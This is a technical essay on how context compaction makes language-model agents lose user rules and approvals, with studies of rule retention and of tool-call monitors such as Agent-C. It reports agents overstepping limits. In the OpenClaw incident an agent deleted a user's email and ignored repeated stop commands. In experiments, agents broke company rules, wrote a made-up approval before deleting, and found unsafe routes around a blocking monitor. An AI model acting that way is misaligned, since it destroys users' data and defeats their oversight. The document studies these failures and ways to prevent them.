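An agent that remembers only a fixed window of recent observations cannot stop an old one from dropping out. A language-model agent's own replies also go into its context, so it can preserve what it observed by repeating it. Suppose the harness keeps the last four messages and the user approves a deletion. If the model ends every reply with "deletion approved", those words remain in the context after the user's message has dropped out.

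Let aₜ be the model's reply, which it computes from mₜ and oₜ. The memory for the next step is:

mₜ₊₁ = the last N messages of (mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

This has the same form as the update of a recurrent network, with text in place of the hidden vector. The agent is therefore a recurrent machine, even though its harness applies a window. A few repeated words can hold the same information as the shuttle's stored bit. An analyst who reads only the last few messages from users and tools will miss those words and may report that the agent acted without knowing.

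The information in the repeated words depends on the model's policy. They reliably indicate the user's approval only if the model never writes them without an approval, or an accurate copy of one, in its context. Toro Icarte and colleagues saw the same difficulty in agents with a writable bit.

If the model fails to repeat an approval, the agent may have to ask for it again, but if the model wrongly records a refusal as "approved", the agent may delete the data.

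### How much a summary has to hold

Tirmazi and colleagues study how large a compacted context must be to answer later questions, and model compaction as two games. The selection game models a harness that drops messages. A player sees all the items in a history, such as messages or tool results, and chooses which to keep within a size limit. A question then arrives, and the player's score depends on how well the question can be answered from the items kept.

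In the generation game, the player may write any message within the limit. The player needs a condenser, which turns the history into the message, and an interpreter, which answers the question from the message alone. For a language-model agent, the condenser is the call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is the later call that reads it.

The generation game is equivalent to one-way communication, a standard problem in computer science. Alice has one piece of data and Bob has another. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob has to compute an answer that depends on both pieces. The one-way communication complexity is the smallest number of bits Alice's message needs for a given error rate. If Alice has the history and Bob has the question, her method of writing the message is a condenser and his method of answering is an interpreter. Any solution to one problem therefore solves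 the other with the same message length and errors.

This lets engineers apply known results about communication to summaries. If a problem needs at least B bits, no model can answer it reliably from a shorter summary. A result that B bits are enough is less useful, because a language model might not be able to produce or decode the message. The equivalence assumes that nobody chooses the question after seeing the summary. It covers a single compaction, and further compactions of the same text can only lose more information.

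A generator can use less space than a selector because it can write new text. Suppose there are n possible items, each log₂ n bits long, and the history contains an arbitrary subset of them. A generator can record the subset exactly with n bits, one for each possible item. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that a selector needs n log₂ n bits, because it may have to keep every item. With 1,024 possible items, the generator needs 1,024 bits and the selector needs 10,240.

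A similar argument shows how much space approvals need. Suppose an agent has made N requests, and the user may have approved any of the 2ᴺ combinations of them. If two combinations led to the same compacted context, the user would have approved at least one request in one case and refused it in the other. The agent would then not know in the first case that it had approval. To know about every approval in every case, it needs 2ᴺ different contexts, which takes N bits. One bit per request is also enough, provided the agent still has a numbered list of the requests.

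Yes-or-no answers to requests take up very little space. If a model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token can carry 16 bits, so 63 tokens could record the answers to 1,000 requests. When a summary omits an approval, lack of room is therefore probably not the reason. Salle and colleagues find that summaries often omit short rules too.

If the agent no longer has the list of requests, it needs more space. Recording which N of U possible items the user approved takes at least N log₂(U/N) bits, a bound that Tirmazi and colleagues use for a different example. For 100 files out of a million, the minimum is about 1,329 bits.

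An agent can also stay safe with a shorter record. If its summary covers only half of the requests, it can meet the know-before-acting requirement by asking again about the others.

### A test with 15,000 web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues used their theory to test Anthropic's compaction service with the model Claude Opus 4.8. They had the service compact a list of 15,000 web addresses, which took up about 500,000 tokens of context. In the instructions, they explained that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half about addresses that had been on the list, and repeated the test with three different lists.

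They compared the results with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item has been recorded. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record an item, a program uses fixed formulas to turn it into several positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To check an item later, the program looks at the same positions. If any bit is 0, the item was never recorded. If all are 1, the item may have been recorded, or other items may have set those bits.

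| Method | Size in bits | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by Opus 4.8 | about 14,000 | 0.505, 0.535 and 0.555 |
| Bloom filter | about 14,000 | about one third |
| No compaction | 7,280,000 | 0.02 |

Always answering "no" would give an error rate of 0.5, so the summaries were no better than guessing. Opus 4.8 had described the general character of each list, such as its many fake payment pages, but this did not help it tell listed addresses from similar ones. In the control without compaction, the addresses were still in its context and it answered almost all the questions correctly.

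The summaries contained less than one bit per address, so even a perfect method of the same size would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. A Bloom filter that wrongly accepts 1% of unlisted addresses needs about 144,000 bits, which is ten times the size of the summaries but only 2% of the size of the original list. Tirmazi and colleagues caution that their result applies to one service, one model and one kind of question, and that a different prompt might do better.

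When a Bloom filter returns "no", the agent knows that the item was not recorded, but a "yes" is only a good guess, because other items could have set the same bits. An engineer who wants an agent to delete files only with permission should therefore use the filter to record refusals. If the user has answered a request and the filter returns "no", the agent knows that the user approved it. If the filter wrongly returns "yes", the agent only has to ask again.

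### Text that the model reads but does not use

With a long context, the model may use much less information than the upper bound K sets. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which the model is given a long list of swaps between cups, some with balls under them, and has to give the balls' final positions. The context determines the answer, so an agent with this context knows where every ball is. A program could find the answer by storing only the current positions and updating them after each swap.

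Yen and colleagues tested 30 models on contexts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, leading models such as GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 found facts in the text almost perfectly. But on the cups task and two others that required tracking changes, these models often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing. The models had instructions not to rely on code. An agent that can write and run a program might do much better, so the results show only how poorly models track changes by reading.

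The position of information in the context also affects accuracy. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the context. The contexts were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long.

Performance tends to fall further as contexts get longer. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models' scores on tests of up to 128,000 tokens with their scores on tests of up to a million. The overall score fell by 24.3% on average, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for the worst-affected model. GPT-5.2's score for retrieving information fell from 88 to 47, although it still learned from examples in the context almost perfectly. Some of the average loss occurred because the testers cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model's context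 window.

Longer contexts can also lead to more invented answers. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the accuracy of 26 models fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most also made up answers more often about things not in the documents.

An inspector who finds an approval in an agent's context therefore cannot conclude that the agent used it. If the model overlooked the approval, it might also have acted after a refusal. The agent would then break the know-before-acting requirement in the run with the refusal, even though it knew it had approval in the run the inspector examined. An engineer can test for this by changing the approval to a refusal, leaving the rest of the context the same, and checking whether the agent still acts.

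### When the summary is false

Summaries can contain mistakes as well as omissions. Each list in the test by Tirmazi and colleagues had 15,000 addresses. Opus 4.8 put the number at more than 8,000 in one summary and more than 10,000 in another. In the third, it first said tens of thousands and later roughly 10,000.

Suppose a user refuses a deletion, but the model writes "the user approved the deletion" in its summary. The agent may then act as if it had permission. At most, it falsely believes that the user approved; it does not know this, because K φ requires φ to be true.

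Suppose that in another run the user does approve, so the summary is correct, and the agent ends up with the same context. The agent cannot tell the two runs apart, and φ is false in one of them, so it does not know φ in either. The pump controller had the same problem because its float sensor could stick at "high".

An agent can know that the user approved from the word "approved" in its context if the word gets there reliably. For example, ordinary code could copy the user's answer into every new context, in a place that nothing else can write to. The word would then appear there only after a real approval. Keeping recent turns word for word also works, but only while the answer is among them. A notes file that the model can edit does not guarantee this, even if the harness reloads it after every compaction.

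When the model writes its own summary, reading "approved" there will almost never give the agent knowledge in the strict sense. Models usually sample each token from a distribution that gives some probability to a very wide range of tokens. If the analyst includes every run with positive probability, the same summary will probably appear in some runs where it is false. Engineers can make such errors rare and measure their frequency, but they then need a probabilistic requirement, like those that Zamir and Moses study, instead of K φ.

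## What happens to "ask first" rules when the context is summarised

In February 2026, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw began deleting email that its user, Summer Yue, had told it to leave alone. Yue was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction at that point.

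The agent then ran commands to delete old messages in bulk. Yue's screenshots show her telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it carried on. She had to run to the computer and kill the processes.

The explanation rests on Yue's own account, which doesn't include the text of the summary, and she was not certain of it. She had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, thought she might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after her later messages. Reports also differ on the damage. Goldman (2026) writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, Windows Central puts it at hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt.

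### Unsafe under every memory assumption

Let φ be "Yue has approved this deletion" and let act be the deletion. Yue never approved anything, so φ was false every time the agent deleted a message. An agent can't know something false, whatever its local state contains. The deletions therefore violate both the plain safety rule and the know-before-acting requirement under all five memory assumptions. By contrast, the verdict on the shuttle that saw a signal once depended on how much memory the analyst gave it.

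Memory still matters for explaining what went wrong. The shuttle's rule, "enter if the bit is 1", was part of its software, and its memory held only the colour of the signal. Yue's rule was a sentence in the agent's context, alongside the emails. Compaction removed that sentence, which changed the agent's behaviour as new software would change the shuttle's. To the user, the agent used to wait for approval and now doesn't, so in practice its policy has changed, even though the model is still the same function from contexts to replies.

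Yue's instruction was in effect a knowledge-based program in English. It told the agent to delete emails if it knew she had approved, and otherwise only to make suggestions. If her explanation is right, compaction left the agent with something closer to "clean up the inbox".

### Losing the rule and losing the approval

A summary can omit the rule or the evidence that the user has met the rule's condition. The table gives the likely result for an agent that follows the instructions in its context.

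| Still in the context | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|
| Rule and approval | deletes what the user approved |
| Rule only | asks again |
| Approval only | deletes what the user approved, and perhaps other things |
| Neither | may delete things whatever the user answered |

An agent that forgets an approval but keeps the rule is safe, and only has to repeat a question. Here the memory assumption does affect the verdict, because asking again breaks the act-when-known requirement under perfect recall but not under machine-state semantics. In Yue's case no approval had been given, so the agent could lose only the rule.

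An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this without compaction. A user gives an agent a task and a safety rule, talks about other things for only about 6,000 tokens, and then asks it to resume the task. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the rule was only in the earlier conversation, and in 1.0% when the user restated it. To attribute a violation to compaction, an experimenter therefore has to show that the agent obeyed the rule while it was still in the context.

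### The inbox experiment

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated Yue's situation with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's summarising prompt. The mailbox held 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. The user asked the agent to review the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but to delete nothing until told to. The delete tool worked without any further check. After compaction, a scripted user sent messages such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

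| Stage | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary still contained the rule in 25 of the sessions, and the agent deleted email in 2 of those. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%). Most agents without the rule deleted nothing, perhaps because the original task was only to suggest deletions.

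The sample is smaller than it looks, because Wang and colleagues did only 20 separate runs up to the point of compaction and continued each one five times from the same summary. The 25 sessions that kept the rule therefore come from just five summaries, and the finding of no deletions before compaction rests on 20 runs. An agent that deleted something in 14% of runs would still have about a one in 20 chance of completing 20 runs without a deletion.

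The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both sets of sessions start from the same summaries and mailboxes and differ only in whether the user's first message repeats the rule. Repeating it cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half, so the missing rule seems to have caused the deletions in many of those sessions. The experiment doesn't show how the agent would have behaved in an equally long session without compaction, because it included no such sessions.

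In one of the 13 remaining failures, the agent wrote a statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. A made-up approval in the context can later look like evidence of a real one. In another failure, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How often a summary keeps a rule

The same researchers built a larger test, ConPACT, for side constraints, their term for instructions that govern how an agent works without changing its goal. They wrote 15 of these, including "show me what you're about to do and wait for my go-ahead", and added each one to the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings (chat, tool use and online research). GPT-5.4 then judged whether the rule was still there after compaction. A human who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with all of them.

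On average, 17% of the rules survived. The table gives the percentage for some of the methods.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

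The 17% average depends heavily on which methods it includes. It is 50% for GPT-5.4-mini alone and 6% for all the others together. The GPT-5.4-mini histories were also longer, at 220,000 tokens instead of 100,000. Keeping only the last five turns was bound to fail because the rule was in the first turn. The chat histories were also artificial, because the researchers assembled each 100,000-token one from about 128 separate conversations on average. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often rules disappear in ordinary use, but the results do show that a method can work almost perfectly in one setting and fail in another.

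Summaries kept rules more often when the history was shorter, when the user repeated the rules or marked them as important, and usually when the rules came later in the history. Asking the summariser to preserve every standing constraint also helped. In the chat setting, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for a second model.

ConPACT also tests behaviour, mostly with multiple-choice questions. In a smaller version with six of the rules, the agent had tools and could respond freely:

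| What the agent had in its context | Responses that obeyed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 27.8% |
| Summary of a history with the rule | 31.8% |
| Full history with the rule | 73.4% |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

Summarising the context removed nearly all of the rule's effect. Perfect recall makes the rule available to an agent but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The agent with the full history still broke the rule about a quarter of the time, and did much worse than the agent with a summary and a reminder.

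### Seven models and nine company rules

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gives an agent one of nine company rules, has it do routine work until the harness compacts the context, and then requests something the rule forbids. The rules include a ban on emailing anyone outside the company and a $100 spending limit. A program checks the agent's action, for example by reading the recipient's address, so the main result doesn't depend on a judge model.

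The experiment covers seven models and 1,323 episodes, but these include tests of deliberate attacks. Each condition has 189 episodes, 27 per model.

| Condition | Episodes that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule in the full context | 0% |
| Rule given, then context compacted | 30% |
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| Rule re-inserted after compaction | 0% |

The rate of rule-breaking after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen points out that DeepSeek broke the rules more often after compaction than when it had never been given them, but the difference (16 of 27 episodes against 10 of 27) could easily be chance.

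The request contains the facts the rule depends on. An agent that reads an outside address knows that the email would leave the company, whether it has perfect, bounded or no memory. Compaction can't remove that evidence, so this design isolates the loss of the rule better than the inbox experiment does. For the same reason, the design can't show what happens when an agent forgets whether someone gave permission.

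Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived compaction, and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Some of these episodes come from the attack tests, but a second check with three judge models and 81 compaction episodes gave almost the same rates, 0% and 40%. Models that write poor summaries might also be worse at following rules, which could explain the difference. To test this, Chen edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary lacked it, and never did when the rule was restored to the same summary.

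Chen also had three models act on one another's summaries. The table gives the percentage of episodes that broke a rule, with 15 episodes in each cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked safe in the main test because it wrote summaries that kept the rules. When DeepSeek wrote the summaries instead, GLM broke the rules in more than half of the episodes. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure and the agent does not, but the agent also matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, one agent had a violation rate of 93% and another had a rate of 33%. Switching to a cheaper summariser can therefore change how an agent behaves, even if the model that acts stays the same.

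Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as the spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break those norms even when they haven't been told to follow them. "Ask before deleting" is more like the spending limit, because deleting old email is normally helpful.

In Chen's comparison of methods for shortening the history, what mattered was whether the method kept the rule. Cutting off the oldest messages led to violations in 38% of episodes, compared with 26% for summaries. A method that always kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule, led to none. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that agents lose constraints because compaction rewrites the context, not because it shortens it. Chen's results count against this, because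 cutting off messages rewrites nothing and still led to more violations than summarising.

### Putting the rule back

Chen's remedy is to pin the rule. The harness stores it outside the part of the context that gets compacted and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It also didn't make the agents refuse too much. In a separate test on three models, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in their full history.

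Pinning requires someone to identify the rule and state it in words. Wang and colleagues automate this with a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness appends to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules in the three ConPACT settings, and the agents chose the answer that obeyed the rule 93% to 96% of the time. A rule in the system prompt may not need pinning if the harness never compacts the system prompt. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations of rules in the system prompt, but it raised violations by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from the user.

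A restored rule stopped every violation in Chen's main test but left 13 sessions with deletions in the inbox experiment. The models were different, and so was the number of chances to fail. Chen's episodes each end in a single action, whereas an inbox session could run to 800 turns, with the rule repeated only once. Shen and colleagues give a bound for this. If the chance of breaking the rule is at least ε at each opportunity, the chance of breaking it at least once in n opportunities is at least:

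1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

Pinning an "ask first" rule keeps it in the agent's context, but the agent can still break it during a long task. If the agent has a 1% chance of ignoring the rule at each of 100 independent opportunities, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%.

After the incident, OpenClaw told Yue that it had written her instruction into its memory as a hard rule. The rule helps only if the harness includes it in the context whenever the agent is about to act.

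### Steady scores and missing rules

The problem may not show up at all in ordinary benchmarks. Salle and colleagues tested coding agents on three long benchmarks and had them compact their contexts at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest, but its scores hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores hardly changed either. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, however, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold.

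One of the benchmarks, ProgramBench, asks an agent to rebuild a program from scratch and sets three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summarising prompt had asked for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the code and notes still on disk, which the agent can read to pick up the task again, whereas the rules exist only in the context.

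They found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions between users and agents. These sessions contained 269 user instructions, and the summaries kept 81% of them overall.

| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Requests to pause for review belong in the second row, so this is the best available evidence on how "ask first" rules fare in real use. The losses are much smaller than in ConPACT, but the sessions came from a different harness, and the instructions were part of the work, while ConPACT adds unrelated rules to old conversations. With a second judge model, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, and instructions about how to work and what to leave alone still disappeared far more often than those about what to build.

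It is less clear that these losses did any harm. On ProgramBench, agents later broke 0.6% of the rules missing from a summary and 0.3% of those still in it. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 missing instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). Agents broke missing rules more often in both cases, but either difference could be due to chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a ProgramBench rule did so before any compaction. Chen's agents broke missing rules far more often because every episode ends with a request to do what the rule forbids, whereas in ordinary work an agent may never have a reason to do it.

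### Testing whether the agent knows

None of these studies measures knowledge in the formal sense. ConPACT and the study of coding sessions check whether a rule is in the text, not whether the agent knows that the user has met the rule's condition. The inbox experiment measures what the agent does, but the user never approves anything, so the agent could not know in any run that it has approval.

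To test whether an agent still knows about an approval once its context has been summarised, an experimenter would need pairs of histories that are identical until the user approves a deletion in one and refuses it in the other. The harness would summarise both. If the same context could result from either history, an agent that had received approval would not know it. Long summaries rarely match word for word, so in practice the experimenter would have to check whether the agent ever deletes after a refusal.

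*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan and Guo, 2026) comes closest to this design. It keeps a claim and a later task the same and varies only the authority of the claim's source. For example, "old newsletters can go" is permission if it comes from the inbox's owner, but not if it comes from a colleague. If the agent's memory keeps the words but not the speaker, the agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it doesn't know that it has permission even when the owner gave it. Zhan and Guo found memories that overstated their source's authority in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model they tested. Agents relying on such memories took unauthorised actions 50.3% of the time on average. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated these actions.

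Even a test of this kind can only show that an agent lacks knowledge, because however many sessions are sampled, a refusal in another session could lead to the same context as an approval.

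## Whether a rule should refer to the agent's memory or to a record

Re-inserting an "ask first" rule after compaction reminds the agent to check, but does not restore what it learned from an earlier check. Whether it has to check again depends on what the rule means. Take the rule "check that the file is a draft before you overwrite it", and let φ be "the file is a draft". The rule has at least three readings:

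- **Past check:** the agent read the file at some earlier time, and this is on record.
- **Monitor's knowledge:** a monitor with the full log knows φ now.
- **Agent's knowledge:** the agent itself knows φ now, as in G(act → K φ).

### A file that changes after the agent reads it

Suppose the agent reads the file at time 1 and sees that it is a draft. At time 2, the harness compacts the context into a summary that omits the file's status. At time 3, a colleague changes the status to "final".

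The monitor logs everything the agent sees and every change to the file. The harness also adds a note to the agent's context as soon as anyone else changes the file. The table shows, for each time, which readings the agent satisfies if it overwrites the file then.

| When the agent overwrites the file | Past check | Monitor knows φ | Agent knows φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1, after reading it | yes | yes | yes |
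| Time 2, after compaction | yes | yes | no |
| Time 3, after the colleague's change | yes | no | no |

At time 2, the agent's context is the same as in a run where it read "final", so it doesn't know φ. At time 3, φ is false, so nobody can know it, but the earlier read is still on record.

The agent can also know φ without a past check. If the harness attaches the file to the user's request, the agent knows the status even though it never called the read tool. A past check is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the agent to know φ. The monitor's log includes everything the agent has seen, so by the monotonicity rule the monitor knows φ whenever the agent does. A log that left out the results of tool calls would not guarantee this.

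### When the monitor can block the action

The table describes single points in one run. Over all runs, the second and third readings are equivalent if the monitor only watches and the agent's context determines whether it overwrites the file. An agent that overwrites at time 2 must also overwrite in the run where it read "final". In that run the monitor knows that φ is false, so the policy breaks the rule under both readings.

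The two readings differ if the monitor can block the action. The agent then requests the overwrite in both runs, and the monitor allows it only in the run where the file is a draft. Every overwrite is safe, even though the agent doesn't know φ when it requests them. Whether the overwrite happens depends on the agent's context and the monitor's log together, so the equivalence between safety and knowledge applies to the two combined.

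A safety rule can refer to the monitor's knowledge if the monitor controls the action. If the agent can act on the file directly, the rule has to refer to the agent's memory. Even with a monitor, the agent may need to know the file's contents. The monitor can establish that the file is a draft, but the agent has to know the text to write an edit that fits it.

### Agent-C and its "Before" predicate

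*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor that blocks tool calls. Agent-C keeps a trace separate from the model's context. For each call, the trace contains the tool, its input and output, and selected facts about the tool's state just before the call.

The predicate Before permits a call to tool P only if the trace contains a suitable earlier call to tool Q:

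For every time t at which the agent calls P, there is an earlier time t′ at which it called Q, and condition C holds.

C can refer to the inputs of both calls, the output of the earlier one and the state at time t. Another condition can limit the rule to some calls to P. In a retail example, the agent may look up an order only after it has looked up the customer by email. C requires that the customer lookup succeeded and that the order exists and belongs to this customer.

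When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies the rules. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the same output, but with commercial models it has to prompt the model again.

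Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, where a language model plays a customer who needs help. The table gives percentages of tasks without and with Agent-C.

| Model and setting | Obeyed the rules | Obeyed the rules and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
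| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

Agent-C's obedience scores are perfect largely because it blocks any call that breaks the formal version of the rules. The last column is more informative, since a monitor could also achieve perfect obedience by blocking everything. In another 17 retail tasks, the customer tried to make the agent break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, the extra checking increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

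Blocking does not always work this well. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites another test on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

### A past event or a present fact

Before places no limit on what happens between the earlier call and the later one. One of Kamath and colleagues' examples requires an agent to open a file before reading it. An agent that opens the file, closes it and then tries to read it satisfies this rule. Similarly, the rule "read the file before overwriting it" permits the overwrite at all three times in the draft example. The record of the read stays true because nothing can undo a past event, but the information the agent got from the read can go out of date.

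This makes Before well suited to preconditions about the past. If φ is "the customer has given a valid email address in this conversation", a reliable record lets the monitor know φ for the rest of the conversation, no matter how often the harness compacts the context.

User approvals are harder to record reliably. Kamath and colleagues added a tool whose only function is to record in the trace that the user has confirmed an action. If the model decides when to call this tool, the record is only as reliable as the model. The user may also withdraw an approval after the agent has recorded it.

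Agent-C can also check present facts by reading the tool's state. In the retail setting, it compares the payment method for a refund with the one in the order's current record. A state check for "the file is a draft" would allow the overwrite at time 2 and block it at time 3, which matches the monitor's-knowledge reading. But Kamath et al. assume that no other process changes the tools' state. If the colleague can change the file's status between the check and the overwrite, the check can succeed even though φ is false when the agent acts.

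### Rule languages without a knowledge operator

Dantas and colleagues define a safety property as a formula about an agent's actions and states in linear-time logic, CTL or a probabilistic version of CTL. Neither these logics nor Agent-C's language has a knowledge operator, so a designer can't write K φ directly in any of them.

This is a small loss for the know-before-acting requirement, because the designer can usually check the equivalent safety rule, G(act → φ), instead. The lack of K matters more for rules such as "ask only if you do not know" and for rules about what one agent knows about another's knowledge.

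Whoever translates a rule from English must also choose a reading, and a solver can't detect the wrong choice. If the author means "the file must be a draft now" and the formula requires only an earlier read, an agent can obey the formula and still overwrite the final version. Translation is already error-prone. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues, however, found that an agent using retail rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Agent-C scored the same as one using the handwritten rules.

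### How coding agents track what they have read

Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes Claude Code's Edit tool, which replaces text in a file. Claude Opus 4.6 and older models must have read the file in the current conversation before editing it. Newer models can edit an unread file if the read tool is available and reading the file wouldn't need the user's permission. For all models, the text to be replaced must match the current file exactly and occur only once, unless the agent asks to replace every occurrence.

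The match checks the file's current text, but only the part that the agent wants to replace. Suppose the colleague changes the status at the top of the file to "final" and the agent edits a paragraph further down. The match succeeds, and the agent gets a note about the other changes only after the edit, along with its result. Newer models can also overwrite a whole file without having read it, and then there is no match at all because an overwrite doesn't specify any old text.

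Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code refused to edit any file that had changed since the agent last read it. According to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an outside analysis of the older behaviour, the tool checked for changes before asking the user for permission and again just before writing, because the user might take minutes to answer. Backup and antivirus programs can update a file's timestamp without changing its contents, so the tool also compared the contents if the agent had read the whole file. Another program could still have changed the file between the second check and the write, though the tool did nothing else in that time. *Fix stale edits* adds a similar check to the code editor Zed, so that the agent refuses an edit if the file's timestamp has changed since the last read.

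A record that the agent has read a file can remain after the file's contents have left its context. According to *Post-Compaction File State Preservation*, an outside analysis of Claude Code's source code, the harness avoids this by clearing its record of which files the agent has read at each compaction. It then reloads up to five of the most recently read files from disk, with at most 5,000 tokens from each, so the text includes any changes since the last read. Clearing the record makes the check that the agent has read a file before editing it closer to a test of what is still in the agent's context.

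Hermes Agent did the opposite. After compaction, it inserted a list of the files the agent had already read, with an instruction to rely on the summary and not read them again. In the issue report *bug*, teknium1 objects that the message appeared to come from the user. The instruction is also a problem for the agent in the draft example, which has lost the file's status and is now told not to look it up.

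Claude Code's read tool used to have a milder form of this problem. If the agent reread an unchanged file, the tool might return only a notice that the file hadn't changed. This is useful only if the agent still has the earlier contents. Anthropic (2026) removed the notice in November, so rereading a file now returns its contents.

### Changing what an agent observes

When an agent opens a file, it can observe something that it couldn't observe before. Barrière and colleagues add an operator for such changes to a logic of knowledge and time. The formula Δ[o] ψ means that ψ holds once the agent switches to the way of observing called o. Let "look" be a way of observing that shows the file's status. The following formula then means that the agent would know whether the file is a draft if it looked now:

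Δ[look] (K φ ∨ K ¬φ)

Switching between ways of observing can only remove states from the agent's information set. Suppose the set is {draft, final} and the file is a draft. Looking reduces the set to {draft}. If the agent then switches to a way of observing that shows nothing, the set is still {draft}. At the next tick, the colleague may have changed the status, so the set becomes {draft, final} again.

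The logic can therefore represent knowledge that goes out of date, but not forgetting. The agent has perfect recall, so it can tell two histories apart unless they look the same at every past time under every way of observing that the agent used at that time. If nobody else could change the file, the information set would remain {draft} forever. A language-model agent could still forget that the file is a draft when its context is compacted. Representing that loss requires machine-state semantics.

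Barrière and colleagues give the example of a system that must keep detecting faults after a sensor fails. The system may succeed even if it could not have done so had the sensor never worked, because the sensor can supply a crucial piece of information before it fails. This relies on perfect recall, since an agent that forgot that information might no longer be able to detect the fault.

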